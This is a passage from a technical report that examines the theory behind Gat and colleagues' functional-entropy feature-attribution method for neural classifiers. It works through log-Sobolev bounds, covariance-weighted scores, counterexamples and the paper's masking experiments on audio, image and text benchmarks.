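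The missing factor does not affect the order of features in a single map, because m is the same for all of them, but it does affect comparisons between labels. The divergence for dog is 0.243 nats, almost six times that for cat, while the functional entropies differ by a factor of 2.5.

Keeping the factor also leads to a more useful result. Let Y be the randomly picked label, and write f_y, m_y and q_y for the quantities that belong to label y. Adding up the functional entropies of all labels gives

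Σ_y Ent(f_y) = Σ_y m_y D(q_y‖p) = I(Z; Y)

The last step holds because mutual information is an average divergence, and label y occurs with probability m_y. In the example, the sum is 0.029 + 0.073 = 0.102 nats. Calculating the mutual information from the label's entropy gives the same answer, since the entropy falls from 0.611 nats to an average of 0.509 once the noisy copy is known.

*A Family of Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bounds, and Consequences for Log-Concave Priors* (Aras, Lee and colleagues, 2019) derives this identity within a proof about estimating an unknown parameter from data. This report applies it to a classifier, with the noisy input as the parameter and the label as the data. Gat and colleagues do not mention the identity. They contrast their approach with methods based on mutual information, which they say need a model of the joint distribution of features and labels. But in their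 own set-up, the noise and the classifier already define such a distribution.

The sum is therefore an ordinary amount of information, at most log 2 = 0.693 nats for two labels. It applies to noisy copies of one input and does not measure how much information the pixels of real photographs carry about their correct labels.

### From entropy to gradients

Gat and colleagues use gradients because they consider functional entropy hard to estimate. It contains the logarithm of an average, which sampling gives only approximately. The resulting error is small, however. Replacing m with the sample mean of n outputs makes the estimate of Ent(f) too low by about Var(f)/(2nm) on average. When the output varies only a little, Ent(f) itself is about Var(f)/(2m), so the error is about 1/n of Ent(f), or 2% with 50 copies. Both approximations come from expanding u log u to second order around m. A better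 reason for using gradients is that Ent(f) is a single number for the whole input, whereas a gradient has a separate component for each feature.

The quantity that links the two is functional Fisher information, the average squared length of the gradient divided by the output:

J(f) = E[‖∇f(Z)‖² / f(Z)]

The log-Sobolev inequality then says that

Ent(f) ≤ (σ²/2) J(f)

Mathematicians usually credit the inequality to a 1975 paper by Leonard Gross. Eskenazis and Shenfeld (2023) explain in *Intrinsic Dimensional Functional Inequalities on Model Spaces* that Gross needed a result for quantum field theory that would hold in infinitely many dimensions. The constant of one half is therefore the same for one feature as for the 150,528 features of a colour photograph.

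Gat and colleagues first state the inequality for σ = 1, so the factor σ² does not appear. The factor comes from applying that inequality to h(u) = f(x + σu), where u is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and x + σu is the noisy copy. The functions h and f take the same values with the same probabilities, so they have the same functional entropy. By the chain rule, the gradient of h is σ times the gradient of f, so the functional Fisher information of h is σ² times that of f.

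The factor σ² also makes the bound independent of the pixel units. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every derivative by 255 and multiplies σ by 255. J(f) falls by a factor of 65,025, but σ²J(f) stays the same, as it should, because the classifier's outputs have not changed.

For some functions, the two sides are equal. Take one feature and f(z) = exp(z). The standard formulas for Gaussian averages are

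m = E[exp(Z)] = exp(x + σ²/2)

E[Z exp(Z)] = (x + σ²) m

and since log f(Z) = Z and log m = x + σ²/2,

Ent(f) = (x + σ²) m − (x + σ²/2) m = σ²m/2

The derivative of exp(z) is exp(z), so the squared derivative divided by f is also exp(z), and J(f) = m. Both sides of the inequality are therefore σ²m/2. With σ = 2, the entropy is twice J(f), so the inequality would be false without the factor σ².

The inequality is strict for any softmax output that varies, because a probability cannot grow without limit as exp(z) does. Gat and colleagues nonetheless cite this equality as a reason to expect a good bound for softmax outputs, since they are built from exponentials.

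### Why the inequality holds

A standard proof adds the noise gradually, and it also shows where SmoothGrad fits in. Let Bₜ be the model blurred with noise of variance t. Divide the total variance σ² into a part s that moves the input and a part σ² − s that blurs the model, and define

A(s) = E[F(B_{σ²−s}(x + εₛ))], where F(u) = u log u

and εₛ is noise of variance s. When s = 0, the input stays at x and the model is fully blurred, so A(0) = m log m. When s = σ², there is no blurring left, so A(σ²) = E[f log f]. The functional entropy is the difference, A(σ²) − A(0).

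Blurring obeys the heat equation: as t grows, Bₜ changes at a rate of half the sum of its second derivatives. Differentiating A with this rule leaves only a term that contains the second derivative of F, which is 1/u:

A′(s) = ½ E[‖∇B_{σ²−s}‖² / B_{σ²−s}]

where the average is again over x + εₛ. Blurring averages both the gradient and the output. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the squared length of an average gradient divided by the average output is never more than the average of the separate ratios. Blurring can therefore only lower this expression, and A′(s) rises, or at least does not fall, as s increases and less blurring remains. It starts at ‖E[g]‖²/(2m), where E[g] is the SmoothGrad map, and ends at J(f)/2. Over an interval of length σ², A must then increase by an amount between these limits:

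(σ²/2) ‖E[g]‖²/m ≤ Ent(f) ≤ (σ²/2) J(f)

*Sharp detection of low-dimensional structure in probability measures* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) states both bounds for σ = 1 and calls the lower one the reverse log-Sobolev inequality. Gat and colleagues use only the upper bound, which guarantees that the functional entropy is small when the functional Fisher information is small. The lower bound connects SmoothGrad to the same theory, because it guarantees that the functional entropy is large when the SmoothGrad vector is long.

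A classifier with one feature and f(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) shows the sizes involved. At x = 0 with σ = 1, the mean output is 0.5 and SmoothGrad is 0.207. The lower bound is 0.043, the functional entropy is 0.047, and the upper bound is 0.052. (These values come from numerical integration done here.)

### One term per feature

The squared length of a gradient is a sum over features, so functional Fisher information splits into one term for each:

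J(f) = Σᵢ E[gᵢ(Z)² / f(Z)]

Gat and colleagues treat the i-th term as feature i's contribution to the total. This term differs from SmoothGrad-Squared only in the division by f(Z), which gives more weight to noisy copies on which the label is unlikely.

Dividing by the probability can change the ranking of features. In an invented example with two noisy copies of an input, the label has a probability of 0.9 on the first copy and 0.1 on the second. Feature A has a derivative of 0.3 on the first copy and 0 on the second, and feature B has derivatives of 0 and 0.2. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared derivatives, which gives 0.045 for A and 0.020 for B. If each squared derivative is divided by the probability before averaging, A gets 0.05 and B gets 0.20. B now ranks higher because it affects the output where the probability is small, so the same absolute change is a larger relative change.

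With two classes, the new score also falls between the two conventions for differentiating a classifier. Write p for the probability of the label and Δᵢ for the difference between the two logits' derivatives with respect to feature i. The probability's derivative is p(1 − p)Δᵢ, so the score is

E[p(1 − p)² Δᵢ²]

whereas SmoothGrad-Squared applied to the probability is E[p²(1 − p)² Δᵢ²]. Adding the new scores for the two labels gives E[p(1 − p)Δᵢ²], which treats them symmetrically.

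That sum is a familiar quantity. In statistics, Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of an observation changes when a parameter changes. If the noisy input is the parameter and the label is the observation, the Fisher information at z is Σ_y ‖∇f_y(z)‖²/f_y(z), and its average over the noise is Σ_y J(f_y). Gat and colleagues stress that functional Fisher information is not the ordinary kind, which is correct for one label but no longer true of the sum over all labels. A theorem by Aras and colleagues gives the corresponding bound, when the distribution of the parameter is the noise itself:

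I(Z; Y) ≤ (σ²/2) Σ_y J(f_y)

For the one-feature classifier, the mutual information is 0.094 nats and the bound is 0.103.

### What each term bounds

Splitting an upper bound into pieces does not automatically give the pieces a meaning, since one can write any total as a sum in many ways. Here the independence of the noise helps. Fix every feature except i at its noisy value, and let only feature i vary. What remains is a function of one variable, with its own functional entropy, written Entᵢ(f). The log-Sobolev inequality applies to this function as well. Averaging both sides over the noise in the other features gives

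E[Entᵢ(f)] ≤ (σ²/2) E[gᵢ² / f]

So a feature's term bounds the average entropy that comes from varying that feature while the others stay fixed.

A property called tensorization connects these averages to the whole:

Ent(f) ≤ Σᵢ E[Entᵢ(f)]

Two features are enough to show why. Let f̄ be the function of feature 2 that remains after averaging f over the noise in feature 1. Adding and subtracting E[f̄ log f̄] in the definition of functional entropy gives

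Ent(f) = E[Ent₁(f)] + Ent(f̄)

Functional entropy is convex, so the entropy of an averaged function is at most the average entropy of the functions being averaged. Hence Ent(f̄) ≤ E[Ent₂(f)], which completes the argument. Repeating this step extends the argument to more features.

The averages can add up to much more than the total. Suppose noise independently makes each of two pixels light or dark with equal probability, and a classifier outputs 0.9 when the pixels match and 0.1 when they differ. (This noise is not Gaussian, but tensorization needs only independence.) The functional entropy of the output is 0.184. Varying either pixel with the other fixed switches the output between the same two values, so each pixel has an average entropy of 0.184 and the sum is 0.368. Each pixel gets credit for the whole effect because neither has any effect without the other. The sum equals the total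 when f is a product of separate functions of each feature.

Adding over labels again turns entropy into information. The result is

Σ_y E[Entᵢ(f_y)] = I(Zᵢ; Y | all other features)

This is conditional mutual information, the amount that feature i and the label reveal about each other when the other features are already known. For either pixel in the example, it is 0.368 nats. The ordinary mutual information between one pixel and the label is zero, since a single pixel gives no clue about whether the two match. Gat and colleagues' scores thus belong with a conditional kind of information, although their paper does not identify it. (The identity follows from the one for the whole input, applied to one feature at a time.)

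A result from Bayesian statistics suggests a use for this kind of information. *Gradient-based data and parameter dimension reduction for Bayesian models* (Baptista, Marzouk and Zahm, 2022) studies how to infer many unknown parameters from data when only some of them matter. It shows that the expected error from ignoring how the data bear on a group of parameters, measured as a divergence, is exactly the conditional mutual information between that group and the data, given the remaining parameters.

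Li and colleagues give a version for a single function, which covers one label of a classifier. Replace f by a simpler function that averages over the noise in a chosen set S of features and so no longer depends on them. Let q_S be the density of the noisy copies after learning the label from the simpler function. In the notation used here, their theorem gives

D(q‖q_S) ≤ (σ²/(2m)) Σ E[gᵢ² / f], with the sum over the features in S

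For a fixed number of dropped features, dropping those with the lowest scores gives the smallest guaranteed error. The ranking therefore shows which features one can average out without much changing what one can learn from the label about those features and the rest of the noisy input.

Only low scores carry this guarantee. A high score means that the error might be large, and the actual error may still be tiny. The theorem also has a lower bound, which for a single feature is

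(σ²/2) (E[gᵢ]/m)² ≤ D(q‖q_S)

so a large SmoothGrad score shows that dropping the feature would do real damage. The two kinds of score are therefore complementary. Li and colleagues found that relying on the upper bound alone can go badly wrong: in a two-dimensional example, the direction it selected for keeping was nearly the worst available.

### SmoothGrad-Squared and the variance of the output

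SmoothGrad-Squared has a parallel justification that does not involve entropy. *Free Bakry–Émery Calculus* (2026) treats variance and entropy as two cases of one construction, based on the convex functions u² and u log u. Replacing u log u by u² in the proof above changes the second derivative of F from 1/u to 2, and the same steps give

σ² ‖E[g]‖² ≤ Var(f) ≤ σ² Σᵢ E[gᵢ²]

The right-hand side is σ² times the sum of all SmoothGrad-Squared scores. This upper bound is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. Both bounds are exact for a linear function. For example, the variance of 3x is 9σ², and its SmoothGrad-Squared score is 9.

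It also applies to one feature at a time. If Varᵢ(f) is the variance from changing feature i with the others fixed, then

E[Varᵢ(f)] ≤ σ² E[gᵢ²]

and the counterpart of tensorization, known as the Efron-Stein inequality, says that Var(f) is at most the sum of the terms on the left. A SmoothGrad-Squared score therefore bounds the average output variance due to its feature in just the way that a functional Fisher term bounds the average entropy. Since variance is defined for negative functions too, this version works for logits as well as probabilities.

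Such a score can give a bound far above the actual variance. For the rippled line x + 0.01 sin(500x) at x = 0 with σ = 0.01, the SmoothGrad-Squared score of 13.5 bounds the variance by 0.00135, but the variance is only 0.00015. The ripple accounts for most of the score but only a third of the variance.

The Poincaré inequality weakens the claim that SmoothGrad-Squared had no theoretical foundation before 2022. If an upper bound on the variation of the output counts as a foundation, SmoothGrad-Squared had one from the start. Nor are entropy and variance the only options. Eskenazis and Shenfeld describe a family of inequalities, due to William Beckner, that runs continuously from Poincaré to log-Sobolev. Rewritten for a non-negative output, the family provides a bound for every score of the form

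E[gᵢ² / fᵃ], with a between 0 and 1

At a = 0 this is SmoothGrad-Squared, and at a = 1 it is the functional Fisher term. This report rewrites Beckner's inequality in this form by substituting u = f^(1/p), where a = 2 − 2/p. Each value of a gives a bound on a different measure of how much the output varies. The case a = 1 differs from the others in its link to mutual information, which the 2022 paper does not use.

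When the output f varies little around its mean m, choosing entropy over variance hardly changes the relative attribution scores. Ent(f) is about Var(f)/(2m), and dividing the squared derivatives by f divides every score by nearly the same number.

### Correlated noise and the covariance-weighted score

Gat and colleagues object to independent noise because neighbouring pixels, like the words of a review, tend to vary together. Suppose instead that the noise has a covariance matrix Σ, whose entry Σᵢⱼ is the covariance between the noise in features i and j. A change of variables reduces this case to the previous one:

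1. Choose a matrix M with MMᵀ = Σ, and write the noisy copy as x + Mu, where the entries of u are independent with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Let h(u) = f(x + Mu). As before, h and f have the same functional entropy.
3. By the chain rule, ∇h = Mᵀ∇f, so ‖∇h‖² = ∇fᵀ MMᵀ ∇f = ∇fᵀ Σ ∇f.
4. Apply the log-Sobolev inequality to h.

The result is

Ent(f) ≤ ½ E[∇f(Z)ᵀ Σ ∇f(Z) / f(Z)]

For independent noise, Σ has σ² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the inequality reduces to the earlier one. The first step of the proof by Gat and colleagues mistakenly replaces z with √Σ(x + z), which also multiplies the input by √Σ. For a pixel value of 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.2, this would centre the noisy copies at 0.1. Their theorem holds with the correct substitution, x + √Σz.

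The theorem was also already known. In 2018, Zahm and colleagues had used a more general inequality that covers some non-Gaussian distributions. Their first example is Gaussian noise with any invertible covariance matrix. The new step in 2022 was to use the theorem to explain a classifier.

To get a score for each feature, write out the product in the numerator:

∇fᵀ Σ ∇f = Σᵢ gᵢ (Σⱼ Σᵢⱼ gⱼ)

where Σᵢ and Σⱼ are sums and Σᵢⱼ is an entry of the matrix. The i-th term leads to the covariance-weighted score

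E[gᵢ (Σⱼ Σᵢⱼ gⱼ) / f]

It multiplies the derivative for feature i by a weighted sum of all the derivatives, giving the most weight to features that vary together with feature i.

The formula that Gat and colleagues print for this score leaves out the division by f, although their definition of functional Fisher information includes it. Without the division, the scores add up to E[∇fᵀΣ∇f]. By the same change of variables, that total bounds the variance of the output, so the printed score rests on the Poincaré inequality and not on the log-Sobolev inequality. (This observation is made here.)

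The terms are no longer squares, so they can be negative. Suppose two features have derivatives of 1 and −0.5, and their noise has variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The weighted sums are 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first feature and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the second. Multiplying each sum by its feature's derivative gives scores of 0.6 and −0.15, before any division by f. With independent noise, the scores would be 1 and 0.25. The total of 0.45 still gives a valid bound, but −0.15 cannot be an upper limit on an average entropy, which is never negative. The argument that gave each term a meaning relied on independence, so it does not apply here. A separate formula in the 2022 paper handles a subset of features by fixing the others and using the conditional distribution of the noise.

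Gat and colleagues estimate Σ from the examples of the class they want to explain. This sets both the size and the shape of the noise, since each feature receives noise as large as its spread within the class. But the inequality holds for every covariance matrix, so it gives no reason to prefer this one.

The matrix can also be very large, with about 22.7 billion entries for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. If all three colour channels share one matrix, the number falls to 2.5 billion. For text, Gat and colleagues use a single matrix for the coordinates of a word embedding, whatever the word's position in the sentence. They also recommend adding a small amount to the diagonal, because a pixel that never changes within a class has no variance, which would make the matrix impossible to invert.

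### Origins in multi-modal classifiers

The idea of applying functional entropy to a classifier came from a training problem. Gat, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers*, studied networks that receive several kinds of input, or modalities, such as a picture and a question about it. These networks often learn to rely on one modality and neglect the others. For example, a network may answer "2" to every "how many" question, whatever the picture shows.

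To remedy this, they rewarded sensitivity to each modality during training. They added Gaussian noise to the input and used the cross-entropy between the noisy and the original predictions as the non-negative function. The training objective included a penalty proportional to 1/J, which was large when noise in the input hardly affected the network's prediction. A second version used tensorization to give each modality its own penalty, with noise added to that modality alone. On a visual question-answering benchmark designed to expose this bias, accuracy reached 54.55%, compared with 52.05% for the best earlier method.

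The 2020 paper also tested a penalty based on variance and the Poincaré inequality. It motivated replacing functional entropy with variance by using the approximation Ent(1 + f) ≈ Var(f) for functions close to 1, which overestimates the entropy by a factor of two. For example, a function that takes the values 1.1 and 0.9 equally often has a variance of 0.01 and a functional entropy of 0.005.

Two years later, the training method became an explanation method. Features replaced modalities, the probability of one label replaced the cross-entropy, and the terms of J became scores to display. Both uses treat a large J as a sign of a large functional entropy, although the log-Sobolev inequality guarantees only that a small J means a small entropy. In principle, a tiny, rapid ripple in a network's output could avoid the 2020 penalty by raising J a lot while barely raising the entropy.

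## Whether functional information justifies the feature scores

Gat and colleagues need four premises to get from functional entropy to an attribution map. Functional entropy has to measure something relevant to importance. Functional Fisher information, which is only an upper bound on it, has to be an acceptable substitute. The data covariance has to be the right choice for the noise. The terms of the sum have to describe what individual features contribute.

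They support the first premise with the intuition that training forces the density of the noisy copies, once updated on the label, to diverge from the original density where a feature is highly important. But the definition doesn't involve training. Bayes' rule gives an updated density for any classifier, including one with random weights, and the two densities differ whenever noise changes the output. A large functional entropy therefore shows only that the output is sensitive to the noise. This sensitivity is still worth knowing for a trained classifier, so the premise holds in a weaker form.

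### A steep classifier

Take a classifier with one feature and two labels, in which the first label has probability f(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−kz)). The input is x = 0, where both labels are equally likely, and the noise has σ = 1. The number k is the slope of the logit, so a large k means that the probability switches abruptly from 0 to 1. Adding the log-Sobolev bounds for the two labels gives

½ Σ_y J(f_y) = (k²/2) E[f(1 − f)]

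For large k, f(1 − f) is a narrow bump around zero with an area of 1/k. The Gaussian density at zero is 0.399, so the average is about 0.399/k and the bound is about 0.2k. It grows without limit, while the information about a two-way label cannot pass 0.693 nats. (The example and the figures in the table are derived here.)

| Slope k | Lower bound from SmoothGrad | Information | Dimensional bound | Log-Sobolev bound |
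|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.565 | 0.797 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.680 | 1.86 | 19.9 |

The log-Sobolev bound is 10% too high at k = 1 and too high by a factor of 29 at k = 100. SmoothGrad's lower bound stays within a factor of about two of the true value throughout.

Zahm and colleagues found a similar pattern with the function exp(−αz²/2), for which they could calculate both the divergence and its bound. When α is small and the function is nearly constant, the bound is about twice the divergence. At α = 100, their formulas give a divergence of 1.81 nats and a bound of 49.5 nats.

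The best reply is that an attribution map only has to compare features, and a bound that is too high for all of them can still put them in the right order. In the example of Zahm and colleagues it does: minimising the bound picks out the best directions to keep. They add that this is not true in general, and it is easy to construct a failure for single features. Let the probability of a label be

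f(z₁, z₂) = 0.5 + 0.1 sin(z₁) + 0.02 sin(50z₂)

with independent noise of σ = 1 around (0, 0). Varying feature 1 alone produces about 20 times as much functional entropy as varying feature 2 alone. Yet the functional Fisher score of feature 2 is almost 90 times that of feature 1, because its ripple is weak but very steep. (This example is also constructed here.)

A sharper version of the log-Sobolev inequality takes the number of dimensions into account. Eskenazis and Shenfeld describe the gain as exponential when the Fisher information is large. Li and colleagues apply the improved version to the average over all possible observations, which for a classifier means the average over labels. For one feature, with independent noise, their theorem becomes

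I(Zᵢ; Y | all other features) ≤ ½ log(1 + σ²Fᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the sum over labels of feature i's functional Fisher terms. This is the dimensional bound in the table. It is much closer to the truth for steep classifiers, but it cannot repair the ranking. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the features stay in the order of Fᵢ. For a group of features, a determinant takes the place of the sum, and Li and colleagues note that the inequality no longer splits across dimensions as the ordinary one does.

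The ordinary bound becomes exact when the noise is so small that the output is almost linear across the noisy copies. Functional entropy is then about σ²‖∇f‖²/(2f), and each feature's score is proportional to the square of its derivative at x, so the features rank in the same order as they do by the size of the raw gradient. The theory is therefore most accurate when the noise is too small for averaging to change the ranking much.

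### Confident predictions

Gat and colleagues present functional entropy as a guide to how much information a network holds about a label for a given input. One might expect a confident prediction to involve a lot of it, but the opposite is true. Move the classifier with slope 1 to x = 10, so that it gives the first label a probability above 0.999 on nearly every noisy copy. The functional entropy for that label is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats. For the label that the classifier rejects, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or some 8,000 times as much, because the tiny probability still changes by large factors. (These values are calculated here.)

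A defender can answer that noise of this size changes almost nothing, so a total near zero is correct. The scores can also still rank the features. If the logit is a linear function with weights wᵢ, each score is wᵢ² times the same small factor, and dividing by the total removes that factor. Score sizes then cannot be compared between confident and uncertain predictions, but a single map is still usable.

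The scores are harder to justify for a nonlinear network. With two labels, each noisy copy contributes p(1 − p)² times the squared difference between the logits' derivatives. Suppose the network is very confident on 49 of 50 noisy copies, with logits ten apart, and undecided on one. The factor is 0.125 for the undecided copy and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each of the others. If the logit gradients are of similar size, the undecided copy contributes over a million times as much as the other 49 together. The map then depends almost entirely on the gradient at one random image, which averaging was supposed to prevent.

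### Choosing the data's covariance

The log-Sobolev inequality holds for every covariance matrix, so it gives no reason to use the data's own. One also cannot choose the matrix that gives the tightest bound, because changing the matrix changes the noise and therefore the functional entropy being bounded.

A better argument for giving the noise the data's covariance, which Gat and colleagues do not make, is that the scores then do not depend on the features' units. Converting a length from metres to millimetres changes how much independent noise with a single σ perturbs it, so the map may change. Noise with the data's covariance rescales with the units, so the noisy copies describe the same objects and the scores stay the same. This is an advantage for tables of mixed measurements, but it matters less for pixels, which already share a unit. It also does not justify choosing one particular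 matrix, since half the covariance of the class and the covariance of the whole dataset have the same property.

Correlated noise makes noisy images only somewhat more realistic, although realism is the more obvious argument for using it. The noise looks less like grain and more like the variation between photographs, but it is added to an image that already differs from the average of its class. If images of a class had a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and the noise had the same covariance, noisy copies of randomly chosen images would have covariance 2Σ around the class average, twice the variance of real images. Covariance also describes only pairs of pixels, which is not enough to distinguish a photograph of a lion from a cloudy texture.

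Gat and colleagues' matrices leave out some of the correlations that motivated their use. The shared matrix for colour photographs contains no covariances between channels, although the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. The matrix for text has no entries for pairs of words.

Using a separate matrix for each class creates another problem, because the functional entropies of the labels add up to mutual information only if every label has the same noise distribution. If the map for "cat" uses noise based on cats and the map for "dog" uses noise based on dogs, the two entropies are computed under different distributions, and their sum is no longer mutual information.

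### Negative scores

A covariance-weighted score can be negative even when every derivative is positive, although the derivatives in the earlier example of a negative score had opposite signs. Suppose a model's output is x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the noise has variance 1 for each feature and a correlation of −0.8 between the two features. Before any division by f, the scores are again 0.6 for feature 1 and −0.15 for feature 2.

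In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) object to negative importance in another method for dependent variables. The same objection applies here. A feature that the model ignores scores 0, so it ranks above feature 2, which the model uses but which has a negative score.

The same paper also supplies the best defence, using a game in which the players are the terms of a sum and the value of a group is the variance of its total. Each player's Shapley value is then its covariance with the full sum. Here the terms are ε₁ and 0.5ε₂. Their variances are 1 and 0.25, but their sum has a variance of 0.45 because they tend to cancel. Feature 2 adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.55 if it comes second, for an average of −0.15. The negative score therefore means that the noise in feature 2 tends to offset the noise in feature 1. This reflects the noise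 as much as the model. With a correlation of +0.8, feature 2 would score 0.65 in the same model.

Other ways to divide the total avoid negative numbers. Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley values for a different game, in which the value of a group is the variance that one could predict from knowing only those features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, convert the features into independent ones, measure importance there, and then pass the credit back to the originals. For linear models with Gaussian features their method reproduces a formula that Genizi published in 1993. In the two examples below it gives the same numbers as the Shapley values of Owen and Prieur. The table also includes the variance that remains when the other feature is known, which Du and colleagues recommend for selecting features. (The figures are calculated here from the published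 formulas, with a correlation of −0.8.)

| Method | x₁ + 0.5x₂, feature 1 | x₁ + 0.5x₂, feature 2 | x₁ only, feature 1 | x₁ only, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-weighted score | 0.60 | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shapley value of predicted variance | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Variance remaining | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 |

The Shapley values are never negative, but they give 0.32 to a feature that the second model does not use, because that feature helps predict the one the model does use. Du and colleagues defend giving such credit when the aim is to see which measurements carry a predictive signal. Someone debugging a classifier would probably call it an error. Correlation between features makes "importance" ambiguous, and the log-Sobolev inequality bounds only the total, so it does not justify preferring one row of the table over another.

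### A formula for part of the input

Sometimes only part of an input needs explaining, such as the stomach in a scan of the whole body. Gat and colleagues therefore divide the features into a group z₁ to be explained and a remainder z₂. They state two inequalities. One fixes z₂ at its actual value and bounds the functional entropy from varying z₁ alone. It is correct, since Gaussian noise stays Gaussian when some of the features are fixed. The other inequality averages over z₂:

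Ent(f) ≤ ½ E[J₁(f | z₂)]

where J₁ is the functional Fisher information of f under the noise in z₁ for a given z₂. The meaning of J₁ is ambiguous here, because the gradient could cover only the features in z₁ or all of them.

If the gradient covers only z₁, as one would expect for a score of that group, the inequality is false. For example, take f(z₁, z₂) = exp(z₂), with independent noise of σ = 1 around zero. This function does not depend on z₁, so the right-hand side is 0, but the left-hand side is exp(0.5)/2 ≈ 0.82. The proof in the appendix uses the gradient for all the features, which makes the inequality true. However, it is then the earlier theorem for the whole input, with one average written as two, and it does not measure anything about the group. Both checks are this report's own. Gat and colleagues repeat the inequality in their conference slides.

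The correct version was available. Zahm and colleagues had proved in 2018 that the gradient in z₁ bounds the average entropy that remains once z₂ is known:

E[Ent₁(f | z₂)] ≤ ½ E[J₁(f | z₂)]

The total also includes the entropy due to z₂, which accounts for all of it in the example. For noise that is not Gaussian, even the correct version needs an extra assumption. *Principal Feature Detection via Φ-Sobolev Inequalities* (2023) points out that an inequality of this kind that holds for a whole distribution need not hold when some of its variables are fixed.

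Applied to one feature at a time, the corrected inequality also repairs the negative scores. Let vᵢ be the variance of the noise in feature i when the noise in every other feature is known. Then

E[Entᵢ(f)] ≤ (vᵢ/2) E[gᵢ²/f]

The right-hand side is never negative, and each feature's score again bounds an entropy that belongs to that feature. With a correlation of −0.8, v is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 for both features, which gives the last row of the table before any division by f. This application is derived here. The repaired score has a drawback for images, where neighbouring pixels predict each other so well that vᵢ is small almost everywhere, and a single pixel can hardly matter once its neighbours are known. Scoring whole patches would make more sense.

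For text, the original method already works in roughly this way. Gat and colleagues score a word by adding up the scores of its embedding coordinates. If the noise is independent between words, the sum for a word with gradient g and covariance matrix Σ is E[gᵀΣg/f], which cannot be negative. It also bounds the average entropy from varying that word while the others stay fixed. (This, too, is an observation made here.)

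### Experiments on audio, images and text

Gat and colleagues compared their covariance-weighted score with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on three tasks:

- **Audio:** recordings of 35 spoken commands, from a Google dataset of 105,829 utterances by 2,618 speakers. The classifier was a convolutional network with 73% accuracy.
- **Images:** CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network that reached 68% accuracy.
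- **Text:** film reviews from IMDB, which the classifier had to label as positive or negative. The classifier was a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, with 78% accuracy.

For every test example, they ranked the features and masked them from least to most important, in steps from 10% to 90%. They replaced pixels with black, sound values with zero, and words with an unknown-word token. If a ranking is good, the early steps remove little that matters, so the classifier keeps working. At each step they recorded the classifier's accuracy and its consistency, which is how often its prediction matched the one for the unmasked input. Consistency is more relevant to explaining a model because it also counts the features behind wrong predictions. The table shows the area under each curve, and higher is better.

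| Data | Method | Accuracy, true label explained | Accuracy, predicted label explained | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | SmoothGrad | 37.55 | 37.38 | 47.22 |
| Audio | SmoothGrad-Squared | 34.11 | 33.65 | 39.40 |
| Audio | VarGrad | 39.95 | 40.65 | 49.19 |
| Audio | Covariance-weighted | 51.70 | 51.09 | 76.28 |
| Images | SmoothGrad | 46.85 | 46.64 | 53.83 |
| Images | SmoothGrad-Squared | 54.35 | 51.24 | 58.35 |
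| Images | VarGrad | 47.47 | 47.14 | 64.97 |
| Images | Covariance-weighted | 57.36 | 54.48 | 65.06 |
| Text | SmoothGrad | 62.45 | 64.24 | 73.89 |
| Text | SmoothGrad-Squared | 64.19 | 64.66 | 76.26 |
| Text | VarGrad | 66.30 | 63.45 | 71.88 |
| Text | Covariance-weighted | 65.72 | 66.30 | 79.36 |

The covariance-weighted score came first in eight of the nine comparisons, and VarGrad won the other, on text. Its lead in consistency over the next best method was 27 points on audio but only 0.09 points on images. The table has no error bars and no random ranking for comparison. The networks were not trained on masked inputs, so part of each result reflects how they respond to unfamiliar images and sounds.

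Gat and colleagues also showed a few examples. When they joined recordings of "right" and "cat", the map for each word highlighted the correct half of the recording. In photographs of two animals, the maps highlighted a zebra's stripes and a giraffe's neck.

The method did not work on a transformer. In two film reviews, the words' scores differed only in the fifth digit, both with SmoothGrad and with the covariance-weighted score. Gat and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism ties the words too closely together. Saturation could also explain the result if "fifth digit" means the fifth decimal place and the transformer was very confident. All the scores would then be close to zero and would look equal even if one were ten times another. Computing the ratios between the scores would distinguish the two explanations.

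### Covariance or blur

The most informative result is the rank correlation that Gat and colleagues measured on images between SmoothGrad-Squared and their own score, which was 0.95 without the covariance matrix and 0.13 with it. They explain the first figure by noting that the output changes little across the noisy copies, so dividing by the output hardly affects the ranking. They therefore expect the two methods to perform about equally well in the masking tests, and conclude that the covariance is important.

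Dividing by the output, the step that comes from functional entropy, made almost no difference to the ranking, so the gain on images must come mainly from the covariance matrix. But the matrix could be used equally well with the Poincaré inequality, as it is in the formula printed in the 2022 paper. The masking tests therefore provide very little evidence about whether functional entropy is the right theoretical foundation.

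The matrix changes both the noise in the copies and the weighting of the derivatives. Gat and colleagues show separate example maps for each change but not separate benchmark scores, so it is unclear which change accounts for the gain.

Weighting by the covariance resembles blurring the gradient. For example, suppose four pixels in a row have derivatives of 1, 1, −1 and 0, and the covariance is 1 for a pixel with itself, 0.5 for direct neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weighted sums are 1.5, 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each sum by the pixel's own derivative gives scores of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, whereas squaring the derivatives would give 1, 1, 1 and 0. The third pixel loses half of its score because its derivative has the opposite sign to its left neighbour's. Covariance weighting therefore favours regions where the gradient is consistent.

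Song and colleagues found that blurring an attribution map improves its results on two removal benchmarks in nearly every case. The masking test here is different but may have a similar bias. If the low-ranked pixels form large areas, masking them leaves the rest of the picture intact. If they are scattered, the masked black pixels disrupt edges and textures everywhere, which a network that has not been retrained is likely to handle badly.

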